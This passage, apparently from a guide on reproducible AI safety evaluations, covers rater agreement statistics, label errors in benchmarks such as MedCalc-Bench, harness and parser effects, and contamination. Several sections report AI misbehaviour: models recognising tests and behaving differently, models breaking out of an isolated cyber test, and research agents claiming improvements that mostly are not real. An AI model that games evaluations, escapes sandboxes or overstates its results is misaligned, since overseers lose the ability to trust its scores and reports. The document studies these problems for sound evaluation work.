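They agree on 15 + 75 = 90 outputs, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater calls 20% of the outputs unsafe. If they did so at random, both would say "unsafe" 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the time and both would say "safe" 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of the time, which makes chance agreement 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

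kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

Kappa is most useful when unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose two raters label 100 outputs. Both call 1 unsafe and 89 safe, and each rater calls 5 others unsafe that the other rater calls safe. They agree on 90% of the outputs, but chance agreement is 0.887, so kappa is only 0.11. Almost all of their agreement is on safe outputs. Of the 11 outputs that at least one rater called unsafe, they agreed on only one.

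Researchers conventionally call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" agreement and anything higher "almost perfect". These terms describe overall consistency, so a team still has to decide how many missed failures it can accept.

The usual form of kappa compares two raters who have both labelled every output. VERA-MH had six raters in changing groups of three, so Bentley and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters and allows missing ratings. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It has the same scale as kappa and is also 0.69 for the 100 outputs in the table. Alpha can also be weighted so that a disagreement between neighbouring ratings counts less than one between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Bentley and colleagues counted all disagreements equally in their main analysis and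 used the weighted version as a check, with similar results. They set 0.70 as the minimum for reliable agreement.

Scores on a numerical scale need another measure, the intraclass correlation, because a judge can rank answers correctly while scoring them all too high. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, had experts with psychiatric training rate ten responses to each of 1,000 mental-health conversations. One response in each set came from a human and nine from AI models, and the experts didn't know which was which. The experts and four AI judges scored each response from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The AI judges gave systematically higher scores than the experts. They were reliable on qualities such as guidance, but less so on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all the conversations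 before measuring agreement, so even a judge that did well on that measure could have misjudged many individual responses.

### How the VERA-MH judges compared with the clinicians

The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). Bentley and colleagues then compared four AI judges with the clinicians' consensus, the rating that at least two of the three chose. Agreement was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for GPT-5.2 and 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

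The agreement figures for the best judges and for the clinicians aren't comparable, because a majority of three people is steadier than any one of them and so easier to agree with. The figures therefore don't show that the best judges are more reliable than clinicians. A fairer comparison treats the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians. When the team did this with GPT-4o, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. GPT-4o was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with each other, which is a good result.

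Sensitivity to high-harm ratings was less reassuring, ranging from 77.4% for Sonnet 4.5 to 84.9% for GPT-5.2. The judges therefore missed between 15% and 23% of the clinicians' high-harm ratings. Sonnet 4.5 also had the highest overall agreement, so a team that chose its judge by alpha alone would have picked the one that missed the most high-harm ratings.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. GPT-4o was too harsh about whether chatbots guided users to human help, and too lenient about whether they asked about suicidal thoughts and kept within the limits of an AI. Across all comparisons, it was harsher than the clinicians in 6.6% and more lenient in another 6.6%, so it looked unbiased overall. A developer who used its scores to decide what to fix would give too much attention to guiding users to human help and too little to the other two problems.

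Agreement also depended on which chatbot's conversations the judge was reading. With GPT-4o as judge, it was 0.92 on GPT-4o's conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's. Each figure rests on only 30 conversations, but the two confidence intervals don't overlap. The gap probably arises because newer chatbots give longer answers that do several things at once, which makes them harder to rate. The clinicians had noticed this problem in practice rounds. GPT-4o favouring its own writing is a less likely explanation, because the other judges showed a similar pattern and the clinicians also agreed with each other most on GPT-4o's conversations. Labels from an old chatbot may therefore make a judge look more accurate than it will be on a new one.

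The psychosis study has a similar gap between its questions. The kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 for its three judges are averages over all seven questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human labels perfectly on whether an answer failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote of the three judges reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether an answer encouraged or built on the delusion. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from 64 answers, but the low one matters because building on a delusion is the failure that makes psychosis a special concern. Overall, the majority vote had a kappa of 0.74, slightly below that of Gemini alone.

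### Settling disagreements and publishing the labels

Three common ways to turn several labels into one are to take a majority vote, defer to one rater, or have the raters discuss their disagreements. VERA-MH used a majority vote. All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings (90 conversations on five dimensions), and two outvoted the third on 113. All three differed on the last one, so the team used the psychologist's rating. The raters in the psychosis study used discussion, which corrects simple oversights, such as a missed sentence, though a more confident rater may win arguments for the wrong reasons.

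The other method is adjudication, in which someone reviews the conflicting labels and decides. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the medical benchmark HealthBench, used adjudicated labels to choose among nine possible judges. Its two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items that both had seen in identical wording (kappa 0.51). Each physician agreed with the adjudicated labels much more often than with the other physician, as expected when the final labels start from the physicians' own labels. This is another reason to compare a judge with individual raters as well as with the final label. The project also excluded any judge that gave the same answer on fewer than 90% of items across three runs.

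A useful file of separate labels has one row for each rater, output and question. Each row includes the date, the rubric version and a code in place of the rater's name. A second file gives the final label and how the team reached it. The team may keep some labels private so that developers cannot tune a judge to them.

According to the study's data statement, Spring Health's public GitHub repository contains the raw conversations, the clinicians' ratings, the instructions for the simulated users, the judging code and the successive versions of the rubric. It also has a branch with the version that the clinicians tested. An outsider could use these to run a new judge on the same 90 conversations and compare its ratings with the clinicians'. The statement doesn't specify whether the ratings file keeps each clinician's scores separate, which an outsider would need to recompute the 0.77.

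The test has since changed. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from May 2026 with 100 user profiles instead of 10. It recommends conversations of up to 30 turns, whereas the clinicians had read at most 20. The simulated users now end the conversation when they expect no more useful help from the chatbot, and many seem frustrated when they leave. In the clinicians' study, the judge received the conversation and the whole form together. Now it answers up to 35 questions one at a time, with each answer determining the next question, which makes it easier to see why a chatbot lost marks.

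Belli and colleagues cite the clinicians' study as evidence that the judge agrees with people. That evidence only partly covers the new version, because the clinicians rated shorter conversations with different simulated users, and the judge read them in a different way. Running the new judge on the old conversations would test the change in judging without new labels, but checking it on longer conversations with the new users requires new labels. Bentley and colleagues call validation of later versions an important next step.

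### When disagreement is information

A majority vote treats the outvoted rater as wrong. Sometimes the rater is wrong, but raters also disagree because the rubric is unclear, the item leaves something out, or competent people have different views. The team can fix an unclear rubric or an incomplete item, but disagreement among competent people is a fact about the subject.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, has the largest set of labels for studying disagreement between human labellers. It uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether answers to health questions meet written criteria. OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's judgments by having physicians decide whether answers met the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. The physicians disagreed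 on 22.5% of the cases.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common label doesn't dominate. Flipping a coin would score a little under 0.5. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. No judge could score much higher, because it cannot match two physicians who contradict each other.

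The physicians mostly agreed on very good and very bad answers and disagreed on those in between. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so the disagreement did not come from a few careless or unusually strict physicians.

Missing information made a larger difference. OpenAI's data includes tags showing why a question might be hard to answer, based on the judgments of a separate group of physicians. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but on 13.4% where the medical evidence was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, but they fill in missing facts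 differently. If a user asks about a safe dose without giving an age, one physician may picture an adult and another a child. The team can add the age to the question, or write into the rubric that a good answer asks for it.

The tags account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. Some of it may come from raters being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same reading only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician rated the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much this matters there. Teams can measure this with little extra work by including some outputs a second time in a later batch. They should also use at least three raters where they can. About 94% of HealthBench cases had only two, which leaves a tie whenever they disagree.

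In VERA-MH, 27.5% of disagreements between pairs of clinicians had one choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". This was both the most common disagreement and the most extreme, partly because a single entry on the rubric's form can move a rating from the top to the bottom. A clearer definition will fix a disagreement that is only over whether a phone number counts as a crisis service. But the profession may have no settled answer on how soon a chatbot should ask about suicide when a user only hints at despair, and future users of the labels should know which disagreements are of this kind.

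Badawi and colleagues therefore treat their experts' ratings as a baseline for comparison rather than as the truth. A team can report a judge's accuracy separately for outputs on which the raters were unanimous and those on which they split. A judge that contradicts three unanimous clinicians has probably made a mistake. When the clinicians split, it is useful to check whether the judge sides with the minority more often than a typical clinician does.

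### Labels made by AI models

Because expert time is scarce, many teams have AI models produce the reference labels and ask people to check a sample. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *BABELSAFE* for a safety benchmark of about 51,000 queries and responses in 13 language settings. They took their safety rules from regulatory documents in each language. Five models from different companies then labelled whether each text broke a given rule, and the team kept the text only if at least four models agreed. For each language, the team drew 20 texts of each of four types and had ten people label each text. The people agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time on average.

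That figure overstates the agreement because it doesn't correct for chance. If half of the sampled texts were unsafe, it would correspond to a kappa of about 0.63. It also applies only to texts on which the models had already agreed. The discarded texts probably included many of the hardest ones, so a judge that does well on BabelSafe may still do poorly on unclear cases. On the other hand, the human raters were online workers whom the team had chosen for their language, and some of the disagreements may be their mistakes about what a regulation forbids. A small set of labels from legal experts would help to show how many are.

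Voting also fails when the models make the same mistake. In BabelSafe, GPT-5 extracted the rules from the regulations, rewrote 1,000 unsafe responses into safe ones and then cast one of the five votes. If it had extracted a rule incorrectly, the other four models would have applied that rule correctly and still agreed on the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues did ask legal professionals and researchers in AI regulation to compare the rules with their sources, which is the right way to check for this kind of error.

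MedCalc-Bench shows how bad labels can get when nobody checks them thoroughly. It tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and work out a standard medical score, such as the risk of a stroke. GPT-4 extracted the facts from the notes, and computer scripts calculated the answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the 1,047 test labels with five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web and run code but could not see the original answers. At least four copies agreed, or came close enough, on 887 labels. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and for another 66, the notes didn't contain enough information or the score didn't suit the patient. Together these make up 27% of the test set. The true share may be higher, since the 160 cases without agreement were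 probably the hardest.

The errors varied. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a value no living patient could have. In another, a script counted part of a coma score twice. In a third, the question asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the most disputed cases without seeing either label. Their answer matched the new label in 37 cases and the original label in 10. Ye and colleagues picked these cases for their large disagreements, so the results support the new labels over the old but can't be used to estimate accuracy across the benchmark. They also show that the new labels are far from perfect. Ye and colleagues point out that a vote among five copies of one model removes random errors but not a consistent misreading of a scoring rule, because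 the copies share the same tendencies.

Errors in the original labels made four leading models appear 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they did when Ye and colleagues graded them against the corrected labels. Developers also train models on such labels. In an experiment with two copies of a small model, the copy trained on the corrected labels scored 13.5 points higher on the physicians' 50 cases than the copy trained on the originals.

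A medical score has a formula, so anyone who doubts a label can recalculate it. Most safety labels can't be checked this way, so similar errors would be harder to find, and people need to label more than a token sample. Ye and colleagues sent the physicians the cases where the old and new labels differed most, which is an efficient way to find mistakes. A team should also include a random sample of cases where the labels agree, to catch mistakes that both sets share.

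Outsiders could find these errors because MedCalc-Bench had published the facts that GPT-4 extracted and the method for calculating answers from them. A separate audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026), found and fixed more than 20 errors in the calculator code alone, including wrong formulas. A team that uses AI models as labellers should likewise publish the prompts, the exact model versions and each model's vote, and mark which labels a person has checked.

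## Packaging the code so that others get the same result

A team can publish every file it used and still leave other people unable to run its evaluation. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched for every benchmark on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination from the two years after ChatGPT's launch, found 31 and tried to run them. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, worked separately on each benchmark. They followed the instructions, ran the example scripts and gave up if nothing worked after four hours. When their results differed, the better one counted.

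Only 24 of the 31 benchmarks had published any code. The researchers got 21 of those to run, but only 12 (39% of the 31) ran without changes. Five had installation instructions with no faults. The usual problems were library versions that no longer matched and scripts that looked for folders that didn't exist. Later benchmarks were no better than earlier ones.

These figures are fairly generous, because the testers knew the field and checked only that the scripts ran, not that they gave the published scores. Repairing a script can do more damage than a crash, which at least makes the problem obvious. When OpenAI released version 1.0 of its Python library, code written for older versions stopped working. If a benchmark doesn't specify a version, each user repairs the code in their own way, and Chu and colleagues warn that researchers who report using the same benchmark may then be running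 different code.

### What to fix and record

| Setting | What to record | How a difference can show up |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The exact saved version, with its identifier | A later bug fix changes old scores |
| Dependencies | The version of every library | The script crashes or handles text differently |
| Container (a packaged copy of the operating system, programs and files) | The exact image and its memory limits | An agent's commands fail because a program is missing |
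| Model | Dated snapshot and the service that hosts it | Answers change in content or style |
| System prompt | The full text, including anything the harness adds | The model refuses more or less often |
| Sampling | Temperature, random seed and reasoning effort | More answers change from run to run |
| Attempts | How many, and whether the best or the average counts | More attempts raise the success rate |
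| Token and time limits | Limits per answer and per task | Answers stop early, or a slow server causes failures |
| Tools | Each tool, its version and its description | An agent can't carry out a harmful task and looks safe |
| Network access | Allowed sites, with saved copies of pages | Pages change, or an agent finds the solution online |
| Judge | Snapshot, prompt and settings | The pass rate moves although the answers are the same |
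| Parser (the code that turns text into a score) | The code, and the rule for unreadable text | Correct answers count as wrong, often for one model only |

Some of these differences are large. If an agent has a 30% chance of breaking into a test server on each independent attempt, it has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. In a test of dangerous abilities, a broken tool or a short time limit also makes the model look safer than it is, so a team hoping for a reassuring result has little reason to look for the fault.

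In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) documents several such faults in his own work. He tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three *scaffolds*, programs that make a model work through a question in several steps. The main study has 60,112 scored answers.

The worst fault was in a parser he wrote for a side experiment comparing commercial agent frameworks on multiple-choice questions. When the parser found no clear answer, it looked for any capital letter standing alone. A reply that began "I can determine that..." therefore counted as choosing option I. One framework tended to produce long replies and another single letters, so the first appeared to score 48 percentage points lower. He found the bug by reading the replies next to their scores, and after he fixed it, the gap was 15 points.

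The parser in the main study took the last answer in each reply instead of the first, because Llama 4 often discusses several options before choosing one. This rule raised Llama 4's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 76.7% to 93.0% and made almost no difference to the other five models' scores. A team that had tested its parser only on those five would have had no reason to suspect that taking the first answer lowered Llama 4's score.

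A parser can also misread an AI judge's verdict. If the judge writes "this answer is not unsafe" and the parser searches for the word "unsafe", it marks a safe answer as a failure. In an earlier version of his paper, Gringras used keywords to detect refusals. When he compared this method with an AI judge on 11,622 responses, agreement was low (kappa = 0.35), and the keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings.

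A team also needs a rule for answers that the parser can't read. In one scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro became 1.6 points less safe if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and 0.6 points safer if they were left out. Gringras reports both of these small differences, which is easy to do and saves readers from guessing. He also excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the limit on output length.

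The model name recorded with a response can be wrong. Gringras had to exclude 2,000 responses labelled Gemini 3 Pro because the service had answered with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A release should therefore store both the model name that the team requested and the name that the service returned with each answer. Gringras also reached Mistral's model under the name "mistral-large-latest", which is a weakness because that name doesn't refer to a fixed snapshot.

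### How Inspect describes a test

A shared framework saves each team from rewriting this code. *Inspect*, a free framework that the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, can run models from more than 20 providers as well as models on the user's own computer. An evaluation in Inspect is a *task* with three parts: a dataset of items, a *solver* that produces an answer to each item, and a *scorer* that marks the answer.

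One example in the documentation tests hacking skills. Each item gives the model a challenge and some files, and the model has to find a flag, which is a piece of text hidden somewhere in the system. The solver is an agent that can run shell commands and Python code inside a Docker container. It has three attempts at submitting the flag and a limit of 30 messages. The scorer passes the item if the flag appears in the submitted answer. This takes about a dozen lines of code, and a reader can easily see which number to change to give the agent ten attempts. The contents of the container are in a separate file, which the release also has to include.

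Running the task produces a log, and Inspect's viewer shows the overall results and the transcript of each item. An outsider can use the transcripts to check whether the agent failed because it couldn't solve the challenge or because a command didn't work. A scorer can return the answer it extracted and an explanation along with the score, which would have made the stray "I" easy to spot. Inspect also has functions that turn logs into tables for analysis. The run options listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai* reference include a metadata field, where a team can note anything the other options don't cover.

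Some of Inspect's defaults are poor choices for safety comparisons. When a task needs an AI judge, the framework's standard model-graded scorers use the model under test unless the user names another. A comparison of two chatbots then uses two different judges, with each chatbot grading its own answers. The user can set a fixed judge with one extra command-line option.

The framework also changes. The UK AI Security Institute lists recent fixes to Inspect, including one for agent commands that could bypass transcript recording, one for a function that left out some items when it read a log, and one for a feature that failed with newer versions of OpenAI's library. If a release names Inspect but not the version used, readers can't tell whether any of these faults affected the results.

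### How much the harness can change a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. It tests ability, not safety, but it provides one of the clearest measurements of what a harness can do. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a single model in two harnesses on the same day:

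| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

People usually quote the best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the gap is 36 points. Changing the effort setting moves the score by 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the Provider Adapter, so an outsider who used the right harness with the wrong effort setting might get a very different score or nearly the same one, depending on the harness.

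The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that the official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. That harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

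TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from another. Many readers never learned that there were two harnesses. TNW had itself published the comparison.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies and the Provider Adapter as a test of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. It now reports results from both, clearly labelled, and publishes its testing code. Results from the Provider Adapter are harder for outsiders to check because even the testers can't see the reasoning it preserves, so they can't release it.

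Coding tests show smaller but still substantial effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs: 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as meaningful progress between models.

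In safety tests, the average effect is smaller, but it varies by scaffold. Gringras found that two of his three scaffolds changed the combined safety score by less than a point, while the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and combines the answers. The splitting usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the model was answering a different question. When he put the options back for 200 items, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

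On a test of sycophancy, the map-reduce scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 do 18.8 points better. The average change across five models was 0.4 points. A developer who relied on that average would wrongly conclude that the scaffold made no difference to either model.

The form of the question also changed which model did better. With multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus 4.6, by 57.1% to 42.1%. With the same questions but no options, Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%. Software marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the others, so part of this reversal may come from the marking. Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to build much of the software, and he asks for an independent team to repeat the study with a different model.

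*V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the harness affected the safety of coding agents more when the underlying model was stronger. Weaker models often caused harm in every harness, while stronger ones might cause harm on a task in one harness but not in another. If this holds more widely, recording the harness will become more important as models improve.

### When nobody can call the model any more

Outsiders can still rescore a model's saved outputs after its provider withdraws it. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) rescored 119 existing runs in which AI agents had carried out research tasks. It used an AI judge to compare each agent's claims with the results in its record, and found that only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real. Repeating the scoring changed a score by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.08 with a different judge.

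The method depends on what the record contains. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 on a measure of whether experiments answered questions that the agent had written down, while five other models scored between 0.29 and 0.51. Shi and colleagues note that a model scores low on this measure if its record leaves out its reasoning. The 0.08 may therefore reflect reasoning missing from the log more than careless research, and nobody can add that reasoning afterwards.

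Saved outputs are also no help with new questions, such as those about composite numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor put to GPT-4. Once a model is retired, nobody can test a reworded item, continue a conversation for ten more turns or check whether a strange answer was a one-off. A team that knows when a model will be retired should collect several answers to each item before then, as well as answers to any items it plans to add later. A developer may keep a retired model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, but this helps outsiders only if the developer also lets them run the model.

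*Open-weight* models avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep the weights. They can also serve as a fixed reference point. Suppose a team reruns its evaluation after a year on a commercial chatbot and on an open-weight model loaded from the same file as before. The chatbot's score has risen from 78% to 86%. If the open-weight model's score has also risen, from 70% to 78%, the harness or the judge has probably changed. If it is still 70%, the chatbot itself is more likely to have changed. GPT-4o played a similar role in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but OpenAI could have changed or withdrawn it at any time.

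A steady reference score is good evidence, but not proof, that a change in the harness hasn't affected the chatbot's score. In the sycophancy test, the same scaffold moved two models' scores in opposite directions, so a harness change could affect the chatbot's score but not the reference model's. Findings from *V³AST-Bench* suggest this is a particular risk when the reference model is much weaker than the chatbot. Using two or three reference models of different strengths would help.

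Open-weight models also need careful records. Gringras ran Llama 4 through a hosting company in a version that stores numbers in only 8 bits, and a more precise copy might answer some items differently. The release should name the exact file, its precision and the software that ran it. Using open weights doesn't keep the surrounding code working, and Chu and colleagues found no systematic difference in this respect between benchmarks that ran models locally and those that called a company's service.

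### A trial run by an outsider

The team can catch many of these faults before publication by giving the release to someone who didn't work on it. That person should start on a clean machine, follow only the written instructions, and note every question they have to ask and every line they have to change. Each note identifies something missing from the release. The comparison with the published results then works best in stages:

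1. Recalculate the published total from the published item scores. It should match exactly.
2. Run the parser on the judge's saved text. Every score should match.
3. Run the judge again on the saved outputs. Most scores should match. When Gringras did this with the same judge, 98.3% of 10,870 labels stayed the same.
4. Send the items to the model again and score the new answers. This stage will vary most.

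The first stage where the results differ shows where to look for the cause. If the results match at the first three stages but not at the fourth, the cause is in the model, its settings or the way the harness presents the items.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers rebuild published tests in Inspect and check that the results fall within 5% of the originals. It reports that larger differences are fairly common because authors often leave out the temperature or the exact service they used. To save money, volunteers often run only a random part of the test, limited to $100 or to 10% to 20% of the items, which makes comparing averages alone quite noisy. If a model's true score is 80% and a volunteer runs 100 random items, even a perfect copy of the test will give a score more than 5 points away from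 80% about one time in six.

Averages can also match by accident. Suppose the published run and the outsider's run each have 22 unsafe answers out of 100, but only 12 of those are on the same items, so 20 items have changed. Whether that is too many depends on how many items change when the original team repeats its own run. If only 4 change, the outsider is probably using different settings. If 18 change, the outsider has reproduced the test about as well as anyone could, and readers shouldn't put much weight on the result for any single item.

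The team therefore has to publish repeated runs of its own. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a safety test for agents, is a good example. It ran all 128 cases three times for each combination of model and harness, and reset the files, saved memory and simulated services before every case. In one harness, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 75.6% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but an outsider who gets 60% can be fairly sure that the gap is not just variation between runs.

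The outsider should then read the items that changed, starting with the exact text that the model received. Gringras's code once left the answer options out of the bias test prompts, so no model in any of three commercial frameworks could choose "unknown", and none did. This looked like strong evidence that the frameworks made models more biased, until he read the prompts and found the error.

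## Deciding who may see the data

The files that let an outsider rerun an evaluation also let a company train its next model on the answers. A team therefore has to decide which files to publish, which to share with a few people and which to keep private. For example, it might publish its harness and rubric, share its raw outputs on request and keep half of its labels private.

### Reasons to hold material back

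When test items or answers reach a model's training data, its score no longer reflects the property tested. This is called *contamination*, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of it. Researchers tested four open *base models*, which continue text but haven't been trained to chat. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a public benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same benchmark with the right answers, though none of this was in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, and it copied a spelling mistake from the original.

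The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four to last, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. It is also incomplete, because it covers only exact copies. In a safety test, leaving leaked items out would make more sense, since counting them as failures would label safe answers unsafe.

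Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on its items, for example by training on thousands of similar ones. The same researchers gave two coding agents 89 familiar tasks and then altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some alterations may have made the tasks harder, so tuning may not explain the whole drop. The equivalent in safety is a chatbot that handles 100 published messages from people in distress well, but fails when someone words the same problem differently. Such tuning needn't be dishonest, because developers naturally fix the failures they can see.

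An agent that can search the web may also find a published test while taking it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination: a search result reveals the benchmark's name, a page supplies context that narrows the search, or a page contains both the question and its answer. In a safety test, seeing the name alone could be enough to affect the result, because the agent can infer from it that nobody will come to harm. Isolating the agent from the internet usually prevents this, but models broke out of an isolated cyber test in July 2026. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) notes that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

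Some material could help people who intend harm. An attacker can learn what to try from a list of jailbreaks that worked, or how to make a poison from a transcript in which a model explained it. Rubrics can be sensitive too. Scale AI's *FORTRESS* tests whether models help with weapons, terrorism and crime. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions to check whether an answer gives usable information. Questions specific enough to do this well may also reveal what a working answer contains. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026), a safety benchmark that combines images and text, uses redacted or schematic examples in public, which show readers what the test is like but can't be run. There is little evidence on how much published evaluations have helped attackers, so teams have to rely on expert judgment about the particular material.

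Privacy is a concern for both raters and users. For example, only two of the six VERA-MH clinicians were psychologists. If a release replaced names with codes but listed each rater's profession and years of experience, colleagues could probably work out who had passed a dangerous answer. Conversations with real users carry a greater risk, because an account of a breakdown can identify someone without naming them. The text of conversations with simulated users carries much less risk. These concerns are inferred from how such data could expose people, not from a documented case of harm.

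### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is in a test may behave better there than it does with real users. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". This can distort a safety score even when no test items have leaked, because the right response to a harmful request is often just to refuse, and a model that suspects a test can do that without remembering the item.

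Some evidence also suggests that models recognise particular tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier study of Terminal-Bench, where hidden checks decide whether a coding agent has done its task. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden checks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. On a task about writing four-part harmony, the newer model listed the exact range that the checks allowed for each voice. That example is weak evidence because singers' ranges are standard musical knowledge, and an AI judge did the counting, but the difference between the two versions is harder to dismiss.

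Publishing test items makes it easier for models to distinguish tests from real use. Keeping the items private helps only partly, because a private item written in the same style as the public ones still looks like a test. A team that wants to reduce this problem has to make its items resemble real use, whether or not it publishes them.

### What secrecy costs

Mistakes in a private test can last for years because only the people who made it can look for them. Outsiders found the wrong labels in MedCalc-Bench and the missing composite numbers in the ChatGPT study because they could read the items. If the MedCalc-Bench labels had been private, developers would have seen only that their models scored badly on medical arithmetic.

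Readers also have to trust the team's account of what it did. Angulo and colleagues examined how well 38 documents, including developers' reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, disclosed the conditions behind one of their scores. Only 5% fully reported what the evaluators had done to keep test items out of training data. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the figure is rough, but the gap in reporting is large. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form for each published score, on which "unknown" is an acceptable answer. Readers could then see whether a question had been considered but couldn't be answered, or had never been considered, though they still couldn't use the form to detect a false statement.

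Outsiders can't re-validate a private evaluation, and that is the drawback that matters most here. When a provider updates the judge, only the team that holds the labels can check whether it still agrees with people, and nobody can check if that team has lost its funding or moved on.

Secrecy also protects less than people tend to assume. Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five types and argue that a private test set prevents only one, in which the items themselves reach the training data. The other four are:

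- **Derivative:** the model has read the material that the items came from. Reese and colleagues based their psychosis messages on published case descriptions, so a chatbot may know the cases even if it has never seen the messages.
- **Temporal:** the model has learned how an event turned out, so a question that should require a prediction requires only memory.
- **Distributional:** the model has seen so many similar items that it recognises the pattern, as with a familiar style of jailbreak.
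- **Acquired:** the model finds the answer during the test.

A team that withholds its items to prevent contamination should check which kinds of contamination could affect its test. If the main danger is that an agent will find answers in its own working folder, withholding the items won't prevent this and will make it much harder for outsiders to re-check the results.

### Four ways to share an evaluation

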